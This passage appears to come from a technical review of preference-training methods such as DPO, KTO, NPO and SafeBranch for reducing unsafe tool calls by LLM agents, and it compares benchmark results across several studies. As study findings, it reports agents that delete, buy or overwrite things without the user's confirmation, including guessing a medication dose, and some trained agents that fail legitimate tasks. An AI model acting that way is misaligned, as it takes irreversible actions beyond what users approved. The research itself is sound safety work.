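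These pairs concern correctness, not safety. The checklist covers errors such as wrong tool names, missing or empty arguments, invalid types and bad formatting. It doesn't cover well-formed arguments with the wrong value, so a call that deletes `/home/ana` would pass all eight checks.

When Cui and colleagues trained on these pairs with DPO, the gradient shrank toward zero, and the correct calls lost probability along with the damaged ones. They attribute the vanishing gradient to the similarity of the responses. If two responses differ by one token, their log-probabilities are almost equal, so the margin $m$ is close to zero and little remains to drive an update. But the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is one half when $m$ is zero, as it is at the start of any DPO run, and the first differing token still gets a full update. A more likely explanation is that the model soon learned to separate the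 pairs, since the same few kinds of error recur in thousands of them, and the gradient shrank because the loss was already close to zero.

Their remedy is Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which scores each response against a fixed point instead of against its partner:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\lambda_w\big[1-\sigma(\beta(h(y_w)-z_0))\big]+\lambda_l\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-h(y_l)))\big]$$

As before, $h$ is the log-ratio of a whole response. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, treated as a constant, and $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ set the importance of good and bad responses. Leaving out the factor $\beta$, every chosen token gets an upward push of $a_w$ and every rejected token a downward push of $a_l$, where

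$$a=\lambda\,\sigma(c)\,\sigma(-c),\qquad c=\beta(h(y)-z_0)$$

A token in the shared beginning therefore has a net coefficient of $a_w-a_l$. Cui and colleagues' argument that KTO protects the correct call requires this coefficient to be positive, which they assume. With equal $\lambda$ values, it is zero at the start of training. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and $z_0=0$, and training has lowered the chosen log-ratio to −2 and the rejected one to −20. Then $a_w$ is about 0.25 and $a_l$ about 0.10, so the shared tokens get a net upward push. cDPO and TD-DPO have the same side effect. The push would counteract a fall in the correct call's probability, but in Ana's pair it would also make `delete_path` more likely.

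With KTO, Llama-3.1-8B's average score for correct tool names and arguments rose from 64.67 to 73.38 across five benchmarks. Four Qwen2.5 models averaged 89.18 on the Seal-Tools benchmark with errors tailored to each tool, compared with 78.96 with only the general checklist. The paper includes DPO in its training curves but not in its benchmark results, so the evidence doesn't show that KTO produces better tool calls than DPO.

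### Penalizing only the differing part of a turn

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, come closer to a test of localized safety edits. They built a simulated office in which each tool is labeled according to whether it computes, reads, writes or destroys something. Sending an email counts as destructive because it can't be undone. A run is "effect-safe" if the user has confirmed every destructive call, the agent reads data before changing it, and it doesn't repeat a write when that would have a further effect, such as creating a duplicate event. A program checks these rules by replaying the calls, so no human or model has to judge the run.

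The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B on correct examples, then continued training it in four ways for 300 steps each. The control run continued the supervised training. The other three also used about 7,600 pairs, each with a good and a bad next turn after the same conversation.

Two of the three runs penalized only part of the bad turn. The penalized span begins at the first token that differs from the good turn and ends before the longest ending the two turns share. In Ana's pair, the span would be `home`, the second slash and `ana`, without the tool name or the closing brackets. One run applied the unlikelihood loss to this span, averaged over its tokens, and the other applied NPO to the span's total log-probability. Both also trained on the whole good turn, with a weight of 1 for the good turn and 0.3 for the penalty. The third run used DPO on whole turns.

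The span is less precise for the mistakes that concern safety. When an agent deletes something without asking, the good turn is a question to the user and the bad turn is a tool call. The two have almost nothing in common, so the span covers nearly the whole call, including the tool name. Repeated writes probably have the same problem. When an agent changes something without reading it first, the bad turn differs from the good one at the tool name or earlier. Of the 18 kinds of mistake in the pairs, only these three concern effect safety, and they account for at most 1,200 pairs. The pairs that isolate an argument concern correctness.

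The table shows the results on the harder office tasks, which add new types of request and irrelevant tools, and on the online shop, which has 17 tools that never occur in training. The shop's unconfirmed calls are purchases, cancellations and refunds in 547 tasks.

| Second stage | Office success (%) | Office violations per 100 tasks | Shop success (%) | Unconfirmed calls in shop | Shop tasks with unrelated changes (%) |
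|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 81.3 | 0.4 | 83.7 | 24 | 5.9 |
| Unlikelihood on span | 77.8 | 4.3 | 62.9 | 16 | 20.7 |
| NPO on span | 77.4 | 0.1 | 71.3 | 16 | 2.6 |
| DPO on whole turn | 78.7 | 0.0 | 67.1 | 5 | 1.5 |

The whole-turn objective produced the fewest unsafe calls on both sets. All three penalties lowered success, and the unlikelihood penalty also increased violations about tenfold on the office tasks. With that penalty, the agent changed something unrelated in a fifth of the shop tasks, as one might expect if penalizing one wrong action moves probability to others.

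### Legitimate calls and unfamiliar tools

Two of the office task types resemble tests of an edit to Ana's agent. In one, the user asks for a deletion and says there is no need to ask first. All four versions succeeded at least 97.9 per cent of the time, so the penalties didn't stop the agent using the delete tool when the user clearly wanted it to.

The other type of task tests whether the agent chooses the right argument. Two events have the same title, and only the date shows which one the user means. The control succeeded in 18 of 29 tasks, compared with 14 for unlikelihood, 16 for NPO and 15 for DPO. The differences are too small to rank the methods, but none of the penalties made the agent better at choosing the right target, even though the training pairs included wrong argument values.

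Success on legitimate tasks with unfamiliar tools fell much more. The office pairs penalize handling items one by one when a single call could handle them all. After unlikelihood training on the office pairs, success at adding several items to the cart in the shop was 30 per cent, compared with 96 per cent in the control. Success at reporting that a product didn't exist fell from 72 per cent in the control to 28 per cent under unlikelihood and 46 per cent under NPO. The losses in the shop remained when Kovalenko and Redchych removed the pairs about needless refusals, and shop success rose above the control's when they kept only those pairs. The losses therefore came from the other 17 kinds of mistake together. No run used the three safety kinds alone.

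Even the supervised training had made the agent less cautious with new tools. Qwen3-4B made 7 unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop before any of this training and 24 after the supervised stage. The agent seems to have learned to associate asking for confirmation with the names of the office tools. Adding each tool's declared effect to its description and renaming the tools in a third of the simulated examples reduced the number of these calls only to 19.

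### Why the span penalty may have failed

The bad spans may have been too unlikely to be worth penalizing. Before the second stage, supervised training had already made the average token in them about a thousandth as likely as in the original model. On familiar office tasks, the original model deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times in 498 tasks, while the supervised model had no violations. Rules had generated the bad turns, so most were not mistakes the supervised model was still making. Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect implies that penalizing such turns prevents few mistakes and can still disturb other predictions.

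An earlier round of the same experiment shows how much it matters where a span ends. The penalty ran to the end of the turn, so it also covered the marker that closes every tool call, correct or not. That round also scaled $\beta$ wrongly for the span and used the original model as the reference. The NPO and DPO versions left between 29 and 68 per cent of their tool calls unclosed. The problem did not show in the training curves, because the loss on the bad turns went to zero as intended.

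The choice of reference model would have caused problems even with the right span and scaling. If each token in a five-token span is already 7 units of log-probability below the reference, NPO with $\beta=0.1$ has only about 6 per cent of its initial strength. With a 20-token span, it has almost none. Kovalenko and Redchych corrected this by using the supervised model as the reference.

The comparison still can't show whether a narrow span is better or worse than a whole turn, because DPO differs from the other two runs in its loss as well as its span. The paper's training recipes also give the DPO loss a weight of 1 and the supervised loss 0.3, the reverse of the weights used for unlikelihood and NPO. DPO's low count of unconfirmed calls comes from one run, and such counts can vary widely: one NPO run made 16 unconfirmed calls in the shop, and a second made 53. Success also fell in a second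 unlikelihood run.

### Two actions from the same state

Another approach leaves the DPO loss unchanged and localizes the difference in the data. In *SafeBranch*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained a household robot agent in simulation on pairs of actions that start from the same state. In one pair, the agent has soaked a paper towel and is about to clean a dusty fan that is still running. The rejected action is to wipe the fan, and the chosen action is to switch it off first.

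Such pairs rarely occur naturally because an agent can't go back after acting, but the simulator can restore an earlier state. When the simulator detects a hazard, GPT-4o identifies the action responsible and gives the agent a hint. The simulator then restores the state before that action, and the agent tries again. The training pair leaves the hint out, so both actions follow the prompt the agent will see in use. Leaving the hint in lowered safe success from 28.1 to 13.8 per cent, probably because the agent learned to rely on it.

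Safe success means completing a task without violating a safety condition. The agent is based on Qwen3-VL-32B, which reads both images and text. The table shows the percentage of safe successes on 32 held-out tasks, then with an extra object in the scene, and then with a different target object.

| Training | Held-out tasks | Extra object | Different target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
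| Supervised, safe actions | 21.9 | 34.7 | 43.4 |
| DPO on whole trajectories | 0.0 | 11.8 | 7.5 |
| DPO on trajectories that all complete the task | 0.0 | 9.7 | 6.3 |
| SafeBranch | 28.1 | 35.5 | 46.9 |

Same-state pairs clearly did better than whole trajectories. SafeBranch's initial supervised training on the safe actions doesn't fully explain this, since the version without that step still reached 25.0 per cent on the held-out tasks. But the two kinds of data differ in the source of their safe actions as well as in where the responses diverge. The safe actions in SafeBranch come from an agent with expert hints, while those in the trajectory pairs come from an agent that almost never completes a task safely by itself. Pairing each original trajectory with its repaired version from start to finish would separate the effect of the hints from that of the shared state.

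The preference loss itself adds less than the headline comparison suggests. SafeBranch beats supervised training by two of the 32 held-out tasks, and by less than one percentage point with an extra object. Lee and colleagues also used those 32 tasks to choose which checkpoint to report. SafeBranch peaked at 28.1 per cent after 30 steps and had fallen to 16.1 per cent by step 50, below the supervised result. All training used a single random seed.

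A shared state also doesn't limit the penalty to the action. Each response gives a sentence of reasoning before the action, and that sentence differs between the two responses. In the fan example, each of these sentences has more than 20 words, so much of DPO's update may go to the reasoning. SafeBranch localizes the training signal to one step of the plan, but not to the tokens that make the step dangerous.

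Generalization to a second simulator depended on the kind of hazard. Accuracy in handling hazards rose from 3.4 to 42.8 per cent for property damage but stayed at 7.9 per cent for food spoilage. In 390 of 743 candidate pairs, the action could be recognized as unsafe only from an earlier action or state, so a fixed list of dangerous words could not have identified it.

### Lower weights for identical actions

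When two plans start the same way, another option is to reduce the weight of their shared beginning. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents*, call their version Safe-Align. If the first $k$ actions of the chosen and rejected plans are identical, each plan gets the score

$$r(y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\Big[\mu\sum_{i\le k}\log\pi(a_i)+\sum_{i>k}\log\pi(a_i)\Big]$$

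where $a_i$ is an action, $|y|$ is the number of actions and $\mu$ is 0.75. As in SimPO, the loss compares the two scores with a target margin and uses no reference model.

In DPO, the shared beginning of the two plans cancels for any value of $\mu$, so the DPO version that the paper derives in an appendix is the same as ordinary DPO for such pairs. Safe-Align divides by length, as SimPO does, so the shared actions cancel only when the two plans have the same number of actions. When the lengths differ, $\mu$ scales the remaining gradient on the shared actions.

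Safe and unsafe plans probably often differ in length, because many safe plans contain an extra step. Suppose an agent cooks a meal in 11 actions and leaves the stove on, while the safe plan adds a twelfth action to switch it off. With $\mu=1$, as in SimPO, the 11 shared actions together get a downward push as large as the upward push on switching off the stove. With $\mu=0.75$, that downward push is a quarter smaller. The weight $\mu$ therefore offsets part of a problem that length normalization created, but it doesn't strengthen the signal on the unsafe action.

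The paper's ablation used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A program checked whether each plan was safe. The last column shows overlap with correct plans on the smaller test.

| Method | Safe plans, 208 tasks (%) | Safe plans, 2,027 tasks (%) | Overlap with correct plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 87.02 | 78.64 | 54.42 |
| DPO | 88.46 | 81.99 | 47.18 |
| SimPO | 91.35 | 84.02 | 52.87 |
| Safe-Align | 95.19 | 86.38 | 53.07 |

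The gain over SimPO is eight plans on the smaller test and about 48 on the larger one. That seems large for such a small change to the loss, and each result comes from a single run. The listed settings also include a supervised loss, weighted 1.0, that the printed objective omits. If Safe-Align used this loss and SimPO didn't, it could explain part of the difference.

Safer plans sometimes completed fewer tasks. In a third test with a household simulator, Mistral-7B's share of safe plans rose from 86.93 per cent after supervised training to 93.47 per cent with Safe-Align, while task success fell from 75.38 to 68.84 per cent. The 2,027-task test doesn't measure task success, so a plan that fails its task could still count as safe.

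One of the paper's examples has the same structure as Ana's command. Pouring cleaner onto the floor creates a risk of slipping, while pouring it onto a cloth is safe. But Huang and colleagues score whole plans and don't report such cases separately.

### Preferences between whole trajectories

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained agents without localization. The study uses ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. Most requests are legitimate but risky. In one, the user's disk is almost full, and the agent should delete files without losing important ones.

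Plaut had 27 models attempt every task and used two of them, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, to score each trajectory from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Each training pair contains two trajectories for the same task whose scores differ by at least 2. Plaut then trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on half the tasks and tested them on the other half, without using the same model to score both the training data and the test results.

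Safety training changed behaviour a great deal. Before training, one agent received a request to increase a patient's medication that didn't specify a dose, so it guessed one and overwrote an existing order. After training, it asked for the dose. Its safety score rose from 1 to 3, and its helpfulness score fell from 3 to 2.

Plaut then trained the safer models for helpfulness, to see how much safety would survive. Let $S_S$ be the safety score after safety training alone, $S_H$ the score after helpfulness training alone, and $S_{SH}$ the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. The surviving share is

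$$\frac{S_{SH}-S_H}{S_S-S_H}$$

It averaged 84 per cent with both values of $\beta$ that Plaut tried. In the reverse order, only 4 to 11 per cent of the helpfulness gain survived. Plaut concedes that the helpfulness training may have been weak. Still, the result suggests that a safety edit can survive further training for other goals.

Safety and helpfulness moved in opposite directions across all the training runs, with an $R^2$ of 0.77. Training on the average of the two scores produced a result on the same trend line, although the data included models that did well on both, such as GPT-5.1 (2.51 for safety and 2.60 for helpfulness). This combined training had far fewer usable pairs, which may have limited its results.

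A non-local edit would be expected to produce this trade-off, but the study can't show that the sequence-level loss caused it. The chosen and rejected trajectories usually came from different models and could differ from the first word. With one of the two judges, only GPT-5 models scored above 2 for safety, so many of the safe examples probably also shared those models' style. An agent could learn from such pairs to stop and ask more often without learning which files are dangerous to delete.

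### Arguments, actions and the missing comparison

The six studies measure danger at different levels, and few of their tests would notice a change in a single path.

| Study | What it trains on | Tests of single arguments | Comparison with a sequence-level loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartagena and Teixeira | No training | In two of six fields | None |
| Cui and colleagues | Near-identical calls | Yes, for correctness | DPO in training curves only |
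| Kovalenko and Redchych | Differing spans of turns | One task type with 29 tasks | DPO on whole turns |
| Lee and colleagues | Actions from the same state | No, outcomes of plans | DPO on whole trajectories |
| Huang and colleagues | Plans with shared beginnings | No, whole plans | DPO and SimPO on whole plans |
| Plaut | Whole trajectories | No, whole trajectories | None |

None of these six compares token-level with sequence-level DPO on the same unsafe calls. Kovalenko and Redchych could come closest by adding one run of DPO with a mask on the same spans as the other two penalties. For pairs that differ only in an argument, the mask would probably change little, because the shared beginning cancels even without it and the closing brackets are predictable. The SafeBranch pairs would make a stronger test because their actions follow differently worded explanations, and masking those explanations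 would move much of the training signal onto the action.
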